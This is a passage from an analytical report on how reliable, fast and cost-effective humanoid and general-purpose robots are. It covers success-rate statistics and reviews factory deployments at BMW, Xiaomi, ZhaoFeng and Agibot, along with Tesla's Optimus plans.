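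The optimists seem to be right about the direction of progress. On RoboTwin, which gives every model the same tests, a Qwen model without robot pretraining kept 32 per cent of its tidy-scene success when everything varied at once. π0.5 kept 66 per cent, and the best Qwen-RobotManip model kept 82 per cent. The loss shrinks as the training data becomes more varied, but it hasn't disappeared, and these scenes are much simpler than an assembly line. It is less clear that more data alone will take a robot from 56 per cent to the success rates factory owners want, because Figure's prediction is about movement errors, not completed chores. Figure could test this by running all four of its models in the same 30 homes and publishing their success rates.

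## Working out reliability and speed from a success rate

A success rate measures single attempts, but a factory needs a robot to work through a whole shift, and a patient needs every step of an operation to go right. Figure's 56 per cent for household chores is plainly too low for either. A rate like 99 per cent is harder to judge, because it sounds excellent but the robot may still fail too often for anyone to use.

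### Many steps, many cycles

If a task has k steps, the robot gets each one right with probability s, and any mistake ruins the whole, then

chance of completing the task = s^k

If each step of a 17-step task succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the robot completes the whole task 84 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁷ = 0.84). At 95 per cent per step, that falls to 42 per cent (0.95¹⁷ = 0.42). This calculation assumes that steps fail independently. If a few awkward cases cause most of the mistakes, the failures fall in fewer attempts and the robot completes the task more often than calculated.

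Repetition has a similar effect over a shift. One cycle every 90 seconds for ten hours is 36,000 ÷ 90 = 400 cycles, so a robot with a 99 per cent success rate fails about four times a shift. It gets through a whole shift without a failure less than 2 per cent of the time. The average gap between failures is

time between failures = cycle time ÷ failure rate = 90 ÷ 0.01 = 9,000 seconds, or 2.5 hours

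At 99.99 per cent, the figure that Samsung's Kris Hauser says factory owners want, the gap is 250 hours, or 25 of these shifts.

### What a perfect score is worth

The margin-of-error formula given earlier comes to zero when a robot succeeds every time, as if eight successes in eight trials proved it perfect. It makes more sense to ask how bad a robot could be and still have a reasonable chance of that score. A robot with a true success rate of s succeeds in all n trials with probability s^n. Setting that to 5 per cent gives

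lowest plausible success rate = 0.05^(1/n)

For eight trials this is 0.69, so a robot that fails almost one time in three would still succeed in all eight trials one time in twenty. For three successes in four trials, the lower bound comes from adding the chances of three and of four successes and solving 4s³(1 − s) + s⁴ = 0.05, which gives only 25 per cent. Surgical experiments are often this small, with eight gallbladders or four rabbits, for example. These bounds are one-sided, and a two-sided range has a slightly lower bottom. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the two-sided bottom is 83.2 per cent (0.025^(1/20)), compared with 86.1 per cent from the one-sided formula.

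Turned around, the formula shows how many trials a claim needs. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, which leads to the rule of three:

failure-free trials needed ≈ 3 ÷ failure rate

Showing that a robot fails less than 1 per cent of the time takes about 300 trials without a failure. For 0.3 per cent it takes about 1,000, and for one failure in 10,000 it takes about 30,000, or 75 shifts of 400 cycles. If one trial fails, the 30,000 rises to about 47,000. Agibot reported six or seven failures in 64,828 operations on an electronics line, which supports a success rate of at least about 99.98 per cent. That is close to the owners' figure but does not quite prove it.

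The robotics company Generalist published some unbroken runs in April 2026 that are useful for practising these calculations. In *GEN-1*, the company claims an average success rate of 99 per cent after about an hour of robot data per task.

| Unbroken run | Lowest plausible success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 86 T-shirts folded | 96.6 |
| 100 phones packed | 97.0 |
| 200 boxes folded | 98.5 |
| 1,800 blocks packed | 99.8 |

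Only the run with the blocks is long enough to support 99 per cent by itself. The bounds are also too generous if the company chose its best runs, because the formula assumes the number of trials was fixed beforehand. In 1,000 attempts, a robot with a true success rate of 98 per cent would produce about three runs of 86 or more consecutive successes.

The trials also have to be independent and drawn from the same distribution of conditions, as *CORE-RL* (2026) points out. A simulator can draw new conditions for every trial, but real trials run on one afternoon share a robot, a table and a calibration, so they aren't fully independent. Figure's trials in one bedroom likewise all used the same bed.

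Comparing two robots takes even more trials. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeded at a pancake task in 15 of 18 trials (83 per cent) and another in 11 of 17 (65 per cent), yet there was still an 11 per cent chance that the second policy was better.

### Long runs

Most laboratories reset the scene before each trial, but in real work each cycle leaves the parts slightly out of place for the next. *Habilis-β* (2026), a report from the company Tommoro Robotics, therefore measures robots over a continuous hour. A humanoid took objects from two bins holding more than 100 and dropped them into boxes moving past on a conveyor. A person stepped in if the robot ran out of time or had to be stopped. The company's model completed 124 cycles in the hour, succeeded in 82.7 per cent of its attempts, and went an average of 137 seconds between interventions.

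π0.5, fine-tuned in the ordinary way, completed 19 cycles and needed help every 46 seconds. It improved to 79 cycles and 95 seconds after training on unstructured play and on recordings in which one cycle ran straight into the next. So a good part of its trouble was that its first set of demonstrations had stopped at each success.

Time between interventions can also fall when a robot becomes more productive. In *Habilis-β*'s simulated tests, faster movement raised output from 251 to 573 tasks an hour with almost no change in the success rate, but the time between interventions fell from 72 to 39 seconds. The robot needed help more often because it was attempting more tasks each hour, even though it needed less help per finished task.

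*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports the longest well-documented run of a large fleet, in which 96 Agibot G2 robots practised packing phones and their accessories into boxes for most of a day. They made 9,834 attempts in 660 robot-hours and had 30 faults, or one for every 22 robot-hours. Nineteen of the faults started with computers or the network and nine with the robot's own hardware. Across the fleet, a fault occurred about every 22 minutes, but faults took up only 1.3 per cent of the robots' time because the other robots kept working. The fault count excludes failed packing attempts, and people reset the boxes throughout.

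Figure ran a longer test in May 2026, livestreaming its humanoids as they sorted parcels for a planned eight hours. Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026) puts the total at 200 hours and about 249,560 parcels, or one every 2.9 seconds. The rule of three also works for time, so 200 hours without a stoppage would mean at least 67 hours between stoppages. This figure applies to the workstation, not to a single robot, because three robots took turns working while the others charged. An investor quoted in Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* said that the same parcels kept circulating, which makes the run a test of endurance on very familiar objects. It gives little evidence of how many parcels the robots put down the wrong way.

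### Good units per hour

Speed and reliability combine in one formula:

good units per hour = (3,600 ÷ cycle time in seconds) × success rate × share of time running

A robot with a 90-second cycle, 99 per cent success and 95 per cent running time completes 40 × 0.99 × 0.95 = 37.6 successful cycles an hour. Running time is easy to overestimate. In the 96-robot run, faults took 1.3 per cent of the time, but on average only 65 robots, or 68 per cent, were working. Most of the rest were presumably waiting for someone to reset the scene.

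Amazon has published enough detail to check the formula on a real job. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that pushes goods into crowded fabric shelves in a warehouse. It isn't a general-purpose robot, but the job is as varied as any humanoids have been given. Across 100,000 attempts, the average cycle took 12.1 seconds, failures included, and 85.9 per cent of attempts succeeded, which gives about 255 items an hour before stoppages. The measured rate was 224, so changing shelves, waiting and faults reduced the rate by roughly 12 per cent, although the two figures cover different periods. People working on the same floor averaged 243 items an hour.

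General-purpose robots are usually much slower than this. Epoch AI estimates that they are 3 to 10 times slower than people, and notes that working 20 hours a day makes up for some of that. Twenty hours is 2.5 times an eight-hour shift, so such a robot does between 25 and 83 per cent of one worker's daily output. Some robots do better on narrow jobs. A pair of robot arms folded more than 700 napkins in 24 hours at 60 per cent of human speed, with 99.4 per cent success and no help (Allinson, 2025, *Dyna Robotics unveils 'breakthrough in robust, real-world embodied AI'*). That is 14.4 hours of human work in a day, or nearly two shifts.

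### How many robots one person can look after

A robot that needs a full-time minder saves nobody's wages. The number that one person can look after is

robots per person = minutes per hour available for faults ÷ (faults per robot-hour × minutes to clear one)

and the cost of each good unit is

cost per unit = (robot's hourly cost + person's hourly cost ÷ robots per person) ÷ good units per hour

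Suppose a robot costs $5 an hour and a person to clear failures costs $30 an hour. A cycle takes 90 seconds, and each failure takes five minutes to clear, during which the robot stands still. The person spends at most half of each hour clearing failures, because otherwise robots would have to wait for help.

| Success rate (%) | Good units per hour | Robots per person | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
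| 90 | 27.0 | 2 | 74 cents |
| 95 | 32.6 | 3 | 46 cents |
| 99 | 38.3 | 15 | 18 cents |
| 99.9 | 39.8 | 150 | 13 cents |

A person doing the same job at 40 units an hour costs 75 cents a unit, which the robot with 90 per cent success barely matches. Raising the success rate from 90 to 99 per cent increases output by less than half but cuts the cost per unit by three quarters, mostly because the minder's wage is spread over more robots. With a minder to itself, even the robot with 99 per cent success would cost 91 cents a unit.

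The formula leaves out the time a person spends watching for trouble. *ARMADA* (2025) reports that most systems that rely on human help still need one operator per robot for this reason. Its own system detects likely failures and alerts the operator. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reached six robots per person by splitting the work of training twelve robots between two people. One walked the floor, reset scenes and called for help, and the other, trained to steer robots remotely, did only the steering. After training, the robots had success rates of 80 to 95 per cent on four tasks.

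Commercial users may be further along. In a post from Physical Intelligence (2026), the warehouse-robot company Ultra reports packing customers' orders for a full shift at 96.4 per cent autonomy, with remote staff stepping in when the robot got stuck. If that figure is a share of time, each robot needed about two minutes of help an hour, and a person who spent half of each hour helping could cover about 14 robots.

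### Failures that cost little and failures that cost a lot

In the table, going from 99 to 99.9 per cent saves only five cents a unit, since the table assumes that a failure takes up only five minutes of one robot's time. Factory owners would dismiss 99 per cent because, on a production line with no spare parts stored between stations, one stopped robot stops the whole line. If the line has 100 stations, each with 99 per cent success, all of them succeed in only 37 per cent of cycles (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.99 per cent each, all of them succeed in 99 per cent of cycles.

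Failures also differ in how much harm they do, as Amazon's results show. In 9.3 per cent of attempts the machine couldn't fit the item in, kept hold of it and put it back for another try. In 3.8 per cent something fell on the floor, and in 0.24 per cent the machine damaged the goods. If a retry cost 5 cents, a dropped item 50 cents and a damaged one $20, then over 100 attempts the retries would cost about 50 cents, the drops $2 and the damage $5. Damage, the rarest failure, would account for two thirds of the total. Hudson and colleagues write that damage has to stay at very low levels for the machine to be commercially viable. In surgery the differences are far larger. A robot can replace a needle it has dropped, but cutting the wrong duct may leave the patient needing a second, harder operation.

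This is also why recovery matters as much as getting things right first time. If a robot makes an error in a share e of steps and corrects a share r of those errors by itself, then

chance of passing a step = 1 − e × (1 − r)

A robot that makes an error in 5 per cent of steps but corrects nine out of ten errors gets through each step 99.5 per cent of the time, and completes 17 steps in a row 92 per cent of the time. A robot that makes an error in only 1 per cent of steps but can't correct any completes them 84 per cent of the time. Amazon's machine does fairly well by this measure, since about two thirds of its unsuccessful attempts did no harm.

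Recovery takes time, though. The Amazon machine took 18 to 20 seconds on an attempt that ended in a retry, compared with 11 to 14 on a successful one. In *π*0.6* (2025), most failures at assembling cardboard boxes happened because the robot ran out of its ten minutes. *Cortex 2.0* (2026) lists situations that a robot can't recover from: collisions, endless repetition of a movement that isn't working, and scenes that the robot has disturbed too badly to put right.

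### The last fraction of a percent

Failures probably get harder to remove as they become rarer. A robot that fails once in 10,000 cycles and does 400 cycles a shift gives its developers one failure to study every 25 shifts, and each may have a different cause. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues that everyday surroundings vary so much that robots will eventually meet situations that make them fail, however much data they have trained on. This applies more to homes and patients than to a workbench, where the owner can control the light and the parts.

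Large fleets help, because 96 robots at the same pace would produce about four such failures a shift. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the robots learned by imitating their successful attempts, and their failures determined which parts of those attempts to practise most. This cut the average failure rate over five tasks from 19 to 2.7 per cent, a sevenfold reduction. Getting from there to one in 10,000 would take almost three more sevenfold reductions. Practice with eight robots made the phone-packing policy worse, while practice with 96 raised its success rate from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent.

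Such progress also becomes hard to measure. On the easiest of the five tasks, arranging flowers, failures fell from two in 120 trials to one in 120, a drop that could easily be luck.

An industrial robot can complete the 30,000 failure-free cycles required by the rule of three in 75 shifts. A surgical robot that removed four gallbladders a day would need 7,500 working days, or about 30 years. A hundred of them would need 75 working days, but hospitals would have to let them operate before that evidence existed.

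## Judging the factory claim: what humanoid robots do on production lines

Figure's humanoids completed about 30,000 cycles at a BMW car plant in 2025. That many cycles without a failure would be enough to show the reliability that factory owners want, but Figure hasn't published how many cycles failed. Companies readily announce how many parts their robots handled and how many hours they ran, but often leave out success rates, speed compared with a person's, or how often people had to intervene. The published totals sometimes allow a rough estimate of the missing figures.

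### Sheet metal at BMW

Two Figure 02 humanoids spent 11 months in a pilot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025). A robot took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed three of them on a welding fixture. Conventional industrial arms then welded the parts and passed them to the main line. The task was difficult because the robot had to place parts to within 5 millimetres in 2 seconds.

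Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that its robots loaded more than 90,000 parts, ran for over 1,250 hours and contributed to the production of more than 30,000 cars. It also lists three targets: a cycle time of 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading; correct loading of all three parts in over 99 per cent of cycles; and no human pauses or resets during a shift. Assembly Magazine notes that Figure shared no data on how well the robots met these targets.

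The totals do allow a check on speed:

cycles = 90,000 ÷ 3 = 30,000

time per cycle = 1,250 × 3,600 ÷ 30,000 = 150 seconds

The 150 seconds is nearly twice the 84-second target, but it doesn't measure how fast the robot worked. It may include waiting for the welding arms or a new rack of parts, charging, resets and the slower cycles of the early weeks. It also depends on how Figure counted the hours of two robots. The 1,250 hours equal 125 ten-hour shifts, or 25 working weeks, which fits the "six months of daily runtime" Figure mentions and suggests that usually only one robot was running. A robot that met the 84-second target would have been busy for 56 per cent of those hours.

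At 150 seconds a cycle, a ten-hour shift has 240 cycles, so a 99 per cent success rate would allow about two bad loads a shift. To meet the target of no interventions, the robot would have to notice and correct them itself. Figure says there were few hardware failures but doesn't give a number. It says the forearm failed most often, and it redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model, Figure 03, to remove a circuit board and the moving cables.

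BMW judged the pilot a success and has since started another with a different task, called sequencing. Figure 03 picks up unsorted parts from large containers and sorts them into a trolley in the order workers need them. An automated vehicle then takes the trolley to the workers who fit the parts (BMW Group, 2026). According to Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026), the robot also uses its whole body to pull the heavy cart along the line. Figure calls this a "first demonstration" and does not report the hours, speed, success rate or number of interventions.

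Figure took its 02 robots back after the pilot, and neither company mentioned a humanoid still loading sheet metal in its announcement. The pilot therefore doesn't satisfy even the one-task statement for factories, which requires a plant to keep using the robot for its task after the trial ends. It does show that a humanoid can work on a live production line for months.

### A workshop that kept its robots

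ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, has used humanoids for a year. Its Kuavo robots, from Leju Robotics, load parts into machines. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports around 1,000 hours of running time, more than 60,000 parts and a success rate above 98 per cent. It first gives the number of robots as about a dozen, then as 15 at 15 workstations. A Kuavo takes 35 to 40 seconds to load one part, while a skilled worker takes about 15.

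The robot therefore works at about 40 per cent of the worker's pace. It can make up for this by working longer:

hours of human work a day = hours the robot runs × its pace relative to a person = 20 × 0.4 = 8

Before allowing for faults, a robot working for 20 hours would do as much as a person does in an eight-hour shift. If it succeeds in 98 per cent of attempts and runs for 90 per cent of the time, its output falls to about 7 hours of human work. The calculation also assumes that the machine the robot loads would otherwise stand idle at night. In a factory where people already work three shifts around the clock, one such robot would replace about one of them.

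Nothing suggests that ZhaoFeng's robots work 20 hours a day. If 1,000 hours is their combined total, each of a dozen robots ran for about 83 hours in the year and took 60 seconds per part on average. If each robot ran for 1,000 hours, a part took 12 minutes of robot time, which hardly fits with a 40-second cycle. A skilled worker could have loaded the 60,000 parts in 250 hours, or a little over six working weeks.

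The success rate matters as much as the pace. At 98 per cent, a robot with a 37.5-second cycle fails about once every half hour. Under the assumptions in the cost example above, one person could look after three robots, which together would load about 243 parts an hour, compared with 240 for a skilled worker. City News Service doesn't report how often people step in.

The robots reached 98 per cent only after more work on site. Their hands couldn't hold the parts steadily at first, and the developers had them practise grasping about 15,000 times. Oil on the floor, people walking past and changing light all lowered success rates that had been above 95 per cent in the laboratory. City News Service reports that training in simulation brings a policy to a score of 30 to 60, that real-world training centres raise it to about 80, and that only data from the production line takes it past 98. The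 robots now handle more than ten types of part, with inner diameters of 80 to 120 millimetres. This variety is useful, but the task is always to pick up a ring and put it in a machine.

The Kuavo's pace seems to be typical. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that UBTech, one of China's largest humanoid makers, put its Walker S2 at 30 to 50 per cent of a worker's productivity and aimed for 80 per cent by 2027. If UBTech reaches its target, 20 hours of robot work would equal two eight-hour human shifts.

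### Eight hours at Xiaomi

Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, has published results from the same plant at three points in 2026, so its progress is easier to follow. In March, two humanoids took self-tapping nuts from a feeder and placed them on a device that finished the fastening, according to OhMyGeek!'s *Xiaomi pone robots humanoides a trabajar en la línea de ensamblaje* (2026). The job resembles the bracket example. Each nut has to line up with a pin, and an angled grip or magnetic pull from the equipment can prevent that. Over three hours, the robots succeeded 90.2 per cent of the time while the line turned out a car every 76 seconds. If each car counts as one attempt, they failed about 14 times in 142, or once every 13 minutes. Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, compared the robots to interns and said they did not yet hold regular posts on the line.

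By July the success rate at this station had risen to 98 per cent, one percentage point below the workers' rate, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). The failure rate was a fifth of what it had been four months earlier. At that pace the robots would reach one failure in 10,000 in August 2027, but progress will probably be slower because developers will have fewer failures to learn from. On two newer tasks, sorting side panels for the centre console and folding parts bins, the success rate was 90 per cent.

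Xiaomi's figure for its workers implies that people fail about once in 100 attempts on this measure, a rate that factory owners would not accept from a robot. This is probably because a worker who misplaces a nut can usually see it and correct it within seconds, while a robot with the same error rate that needed somebody's help each time would disrupt production far more. The robots kept up with a line that needs a nut loaded every 76 seconds, but that doesn't show they are as fast as workers, who may need only part of that time and do something else with the rest.

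In November, Xiaomi showed a film of humanoids sorting console panels for a whole shift. The panels are large, flexible and irregular, and the robots had to use both arms to take them from containers and put them in racks in the order the cars came down the line. According to Innovation Post's *Xiaomi ci riesce*, the counter in the film reaches 8 hours and 5 minutes, with one recharge after about three hours of work and another after six. Xiaomi didn't say how long the recharges took. If each took an hour, the shift's work would have taken ten hours. When a robot dropped a panel, a third robot, with a humanlike torso on wheels, picked it up.

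The company says the robots met the station's demand for the day. At one set of panels every 76 seconds, that would be about 380 sets, and at July's success rate about 38 of them would have needed a second attempt or help. But according to Estado de Minas' *Xiaomi anuncia jornada de oito horas de robô humanoide em fábrica* (2026), Xiaomi didn't disclose the number of panels, the success rate over the shift, or whether people had to intervene.

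### Tablets in Nanchang

The best published success rates come from Agibot's G2, which has a humanlike upper body on wheels. In April 2026, four of these robots worked an eight-hour shift at Longcheer's tablet factory in Nanchang. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports that they did final quality checks, took 18 to 20 seconds per operation, processed 310 units an hour and succeeded more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The newspaper calls their speed fully comparable to a person's but doesn't give the person's time. Four robots at 20 seconds per operation could do 720 operations an hour, so either each tablet needed more than one operation or the robots were often waiting.

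The six-day broadcast from the same factory, in which the robots failed six or seven times in 64,828 operations, covered four kinds of work, including testing tablets, sorting out defective ones and moving materials. CHIP's *Roboty humanoidalne zmieniają przemysł. AGIBOT G2 udowadnia skuteczność w prawdziwej fabryce!* (2026) describes the broadcast as running without a break, but it totalled 64 hours, or less than 11 hours a day. The robots contributed to 17,625 tablets, or about 275 an hour, slightly fewer than in April.

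These results are much better than those of ZhaoFeng or Xiaomi, partly because the work is easier to control. Tablets are rigid and identical, and they reach the robot in nearly the same position each time, whereas Xiaomi's panels bend and lie at different angles. The G2 can cope with a shift of up to 1 centimetre, according to 24 Chasa. Agibot supplied these results itself.

| Robot and task | Robots | Hours | Success rate (%) | Pace | Interventions |
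|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 at BMW: loading sheet metal | 2 | 1,250 | Not disclosed; target over 99 | About 150 s a cycle overall; target 84 s | Not disclosed; target none |
| Figure 03 at BMW: sequencing parts | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Kuavo at ZhaoFeng: loading bearing parts | 12 to 15 | About 1,000 | Over 98 | 35 to 40 s; skilled worker 15 s | Not given |
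| Xiaomi: placing nuts | 2 | 3 in March | 90.2, then 98 by July | Kept up with a 76 s line | Not given |
| Xiaomi: sorting panels | 2, and a helper robot | 8 | Not disclosed; 90 in July | Met the day's demand, according to Xiaomi | Not disclosed |
| Agibot G2 at Longcheer: checking tablets | 4 | 8 | Over 99.9 | 18 to 20 s; "comparable" to a person | Not given |
| Agibot G2 at Longcheer: four kinds of work | Not given | 64 | 99.99 | About 275 tablets an hour | Not given |

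ZhaoFeng's robots probably satisfy the one-task statement, because the factory has kept them for a year. No deployment in the table satisfies the several-tasks statement, which requires the same model of robot to do several jobs, including some assembly, at an average worker's pace and error rate. Agibot comes closest on pace and errors, but its robots only check, sort and carry tablets. Xiaomi's robots do some assembly, but their error rate is still twice that of its workers.

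### The arm that is bolted to the floor

General-purpose robots usually compete with fixed industrial arms, which can load a part in as little as 10 seconds, according to City News Service. At that speed, an arm loads 360 parts an hour, compared with 240 for a skilled worker and about 96 for a Kuavo humanoid. A factory that makes the same part all year has no reason to choose the humanoid.

Humanoids have a better case when the product changes often. An engineer has to fit the arm with new tools and adapt it to each new part, and smaller factories that switch products frequently therefore still load their machines by hand. Suppose that resetting the arm takes four hours longer than resetting the humanoid. The two would finish a batch at the same time if its size were

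extra set-up time ÷ extra time per part = 14,400 ÷ (37.5 − 10) ≈ 520 parts

The humanoid would finish smaller batches sooner. But a worker who needs no set-up time would finish a batch of any size sooner than the humanoid, so the humanoid still has to cost less or work longer hours to compete.

The four hours are an assumption, and a real humanoid also takes time to reset. According to Jacobs, a person has to change the Walker S2's hands or tools between tasks, and UBTech is developing a hand that would make this unnecessary. ZhaoFeng's developers had to adapt its robots to their workstations and refine the training data on site. Such adaptation will take less effort as policies cope better with new conditions. For now, though, switching a humanoid to a new job takes more than "loading new software".

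Fixed arms are also becoming more flexible, using some of the same technology as humanoids. At Shanghai's industrial fair in the autumn of 2026, the robot maker Flexiv showed arms that use cameras and force sensing to plug memory cards and fans into running servers. A factory in Shanghai already uses the memory-card system, according to City News Service. Better control policies could therefore help fixed arms, which are cheaper, as much as they help humanoids. Figure says that traditional automation can't do its sequencing task at BMW, which may be true of an arm that repeats one programmed movement. But Amazon's stowing machine, which is neither humanoid nor general-purpose, already handles goods of many shapes at almost a worker's pace.

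The case for general-purpose robots does not depend on legs either. Factory floors are flat, and there wheels are steadier than legs, use less energy, need fewer motors and leave room for a larger battery, as Estado de Minas notes. Agibot's G2 and the robot that picked up Xiaomi's dropped panel both run on wheels. Legs would matter more in places with stairs or obstacles.

### Optimus before its first customer

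Elon Musk's forecast about surgeons rests on Tesla's Optimus, which has gone into production but has not yet reached outside customers. Tesla announced on 21 October 2026 that it had begun building the robot in Fremont, California, on a line with a planned capacity of a million a year. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus el mismo día* (2026) reports that Tesla called these its first "production-quality" robots but gave neither a price nor the number built. Tesla also did not disclose orders or revenue from robots, according to 易 (2026) in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*.

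A million robots a year is about 20,000 a week. At that rate, Tesla would match the world's humanoid shipments for the first half of 2026 in nine days. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) reports that Musk aims to reach that rate by the end of 2027. Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, quotes Musk as saying that it would probably take "a year, maybe longer", and cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* (2026) reports that Tesla is still changing parts of the design. The robot has about 10,000 parts, few of which had an existing supply chain, and the scarcest part will limit how fast Tesla can build it.

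Tesla will send its first robots to the Optimus Academy instead of having them make cars. There, 10,000 to 20,000 robots will practise tasks to produce training data, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. Tesla's cars collect such data while their owners drive, and Musk said the lack of a similar fleet for Optimus was a big difference between the two products. Ken Goldberg had raised the problem that general-purpose robots can't gather data before they exist. Tesla's plan addresses this by building the robots before they are useful and paying for their practice. In January 2026 Musk had said that no Optimus was doing useful work in Tesla's factories and that the several hundred robots there were learning, according to Electrek.

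Musk expects to deliver Optimus to other companies at the end of 2027, for dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial jobs, and has told investors not to expect large sales that year. He said Tesla must first improve the robot's AI, mechanical reliability and service life. The hands are the hardest part of the hardware. In an interview earlier in October, reported in Teslarati's *Why Elon Musk’s target date for buying an Optimus robot is harder*, Musk said that one of the hardest things for a hand was combining precision with force, as in driving a small screw into wood. He also said it was difficult to make touch sensors that deform elastically and don't break after "a few thousand cycles".

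That figure is a serious problem for factory work. A hand that grasps one part every 40 seconds makes 3,000 grasps in about 33 hours, so a robot working 20 hours a day would wear out its sensors in less than two days. Robots can do some jobs without touch, but touch helps most with fitting parts together.

If Tesla keeps to its plan, its first outside customers will receive robots for simple industrial jobs about a year before December 2028, Musk's deadline for the surgery claim. Meeting the production target could provide enough robots for these customers, but the robots' hands would also have to last.

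### What buyers have agreed to

Contracts can be better evidence than production targets, because a buyer risks its own money and usually sets conditions. GXO, which runs warehouses for other companies, agreed in November 2026 to expand its work with Apptronik, the maker of the humanoid Apollo. According to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), the companies will begin trials in 2027 of picking, packing, sorting and moving boxes, and will judge each use against agreed measures of productivity and safety. If the robots meet those measures, GXO will start deploying them in North America in late 2027 and work towards 1,000 worldwide over four years.

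So the two companies have firmly committed only to trials. They have worked together since 2024 and still have to validate the safety, security and technical requirements for using the robots at scale. GXO will pay for the robots as a service instead of buying them, which usually leaves more of the risk with the maker, so an expansion after the trials would be good evidence that the robots are worth their cost.

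Volvo Cars announced in November 2026 that it was training AEON, a wheeled humanoid from Hexagon Robotics, at its plant in Ghent, Belgium. The robot's first task is to position components in two fixtures. eWeek's *Volvo’s Humanoid Robots Get Their First Factory Assignment Ahead of 2027 Pilot* (2026) reports that a wider pilot will follow in the first half of 2027 and that Volvo is aiming for production use by mid-year. After each task works, Volvo plans to teach AEON to handle several components and move between workstations. The announcement has no figures for speed, success or fleet size.

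Volvo says that Hexagon's AEON robot can carry 10 kilograms, while Hexagon gives limits of 15 kilograms for a short time and 8 continuously. The continuous limit applies to a robot that works whole shifts, so a 10-kilogram part would be too heavy for it. Hexagon also said in June that AEON had begun production tasks at BMW's plant in Leipzig, and that the company was aiming for regular production at the end of 2026.

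Warehouses are slightly ahead of assembly lines in using humanoid robots. Agility Robotics' Digit already works for paying customers, and a Toyota plant in Ontario also uses it, according to Electrek. The largest order for factory work may come from Jack Technology, a Chinese sewing machine maker that plans to acquire 2,000 humanoids to make garments, but eWeek reports only the plan.

### Shipped robots and working robots

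IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, 432 per cent more than a year earlier, while the market's value rose by 322 per cent to $740 million, according to City News Service. The average robot therefore cost about $30,000, around a fifth less than a year before. Growth and falling prices show that makers can build these machines and find buyers, but not that the robots do work a factory would otherwise pay people to do.

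A shipped robot may go to a laboratory, a stage show, a training centre or a shop entrance. Agibot says it shipped 9,700 robots in the first half of the year, more than 43 per cent of the world total. That would make the total 22,500 or less, so Agibot and IDC must be counting differently. In October, Agibot presented deployments on the Longcheer line, in Shangri-La hotels and at a Chimelong amusement park, where almost 500 robots were in regular use, according to 天极网's *智元创新日发布Worken，具身智能开始从“能干活”走向“算产出* (2026). The deployments in the table above involve some two dozen robots, roughly one for every 1,000 that IDC counted. The real number at work must be larger, because many factories publish nothing, but there is no reliable published count. Marco Wang, an analyst at Interact Analysis, told the Financial Times that many Chinese deployments were still proofs of concept, as Jacobs reports.

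Agibot itself has proposed a better measure than shipments. AGIBOT (2026) calls it Worken, a blend of "work" and "token", and defines it as

Worken = number of active robots × autonomous working hours × output efficiency ratio

The first factor excludes robots in storage, and the second excludes hours when a robot is switched on but not working by itself. The third compares the robot's acceptable output with a benchmark for the task, such as a worker's output. The result is the number of hours people would have needed for the same work.

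ZhaoFeng's robots ran for about 1,000 hours and averaged 60 seconds a part, compared with 15 for a worker. Their speed ratio is therefore 0.25, and their Worken for the year is 250. At BMW, the only available benchmark is the required 84-second cycle, which gives Figure's robots a Worken of 1,250 × 84 ÷ 150 = 700. Together, these two deployments, among the best-documented for humanoid robots, have done about 950 hours of human work, roughly half of what one full-time employee does in a year.

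Worken has weaknesses too. A thousand robots working at a tenth of a person's pace score the same as a hundred working at full pace, although they cost ten times as much. Time that people spend clearing faults lowers the score only if the robot also stops. A company that chooses its own benchmark can raise its score by picking a slow worker. Worken is also still only Agibot's proposal, not an industry standard. But if companies published it next to their shipments, along with the number of people minding the robots, outsiders could see whether the robots' work was growing as fast as their number.

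### The work that nobody has handed over

In these deployments, humanoids do little except pick up parts and put them somewhere else. That is a large share of factory labour, but a plant without production workers would also need robots for the other jobs. City News Service does not expect humanoids to take on wiring harnesses, welding, painting or polishing in car production for at least eight years, which would be 2034 or later. Fixed robots already do much of the welding and painting in car plants, but people still install most wiring harnesses, so harnesses are a better test of humanoids. A harness is a bundle of cables that sags and twists as a worker feeds it through the car body, and the worker often has to push its connectors into place by feel, behind a panel.

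The deployments don't cover changeovers either. When a line switches to a new product, staff swap fixtures and tools, adjust the machines, then run and measure a few test parts. Every step is different, and a mistake can spoil the whole batch. Fault-finding is harder still. When a line stops, a technician has to work out whether the cause is a worn gripper, a dirty sensor, a bad batch of parts or a fault two stations back, and then reach into the machine to repair it. A language model could help with the diagnosis, but the repair needs hands that can loosen a seized bolt without breaking it, which takes the combination of precision and force that Musk describes as unsolved. None of the deployments covers fault-finding, reworking faulty products or training new colleagues.

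These gaps most weaken the one-plant and whole-network statements. Four years remain until the end of 2030, and the best-documented humanoids still do single handling tasks, mostly under engineers' supervision. To do most of the handling and assembly, general-purpose robots would have to learn jobs that no company has reported trying on a live line. ZhaoFeng is exploring a small step in that direction. One of its lines has 26 to 28 workstations, and robots that calibrated their positions outside working hours could add two to three hours of production a day.

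## Judging the surgery claim: what robots do without a surgeon's hands

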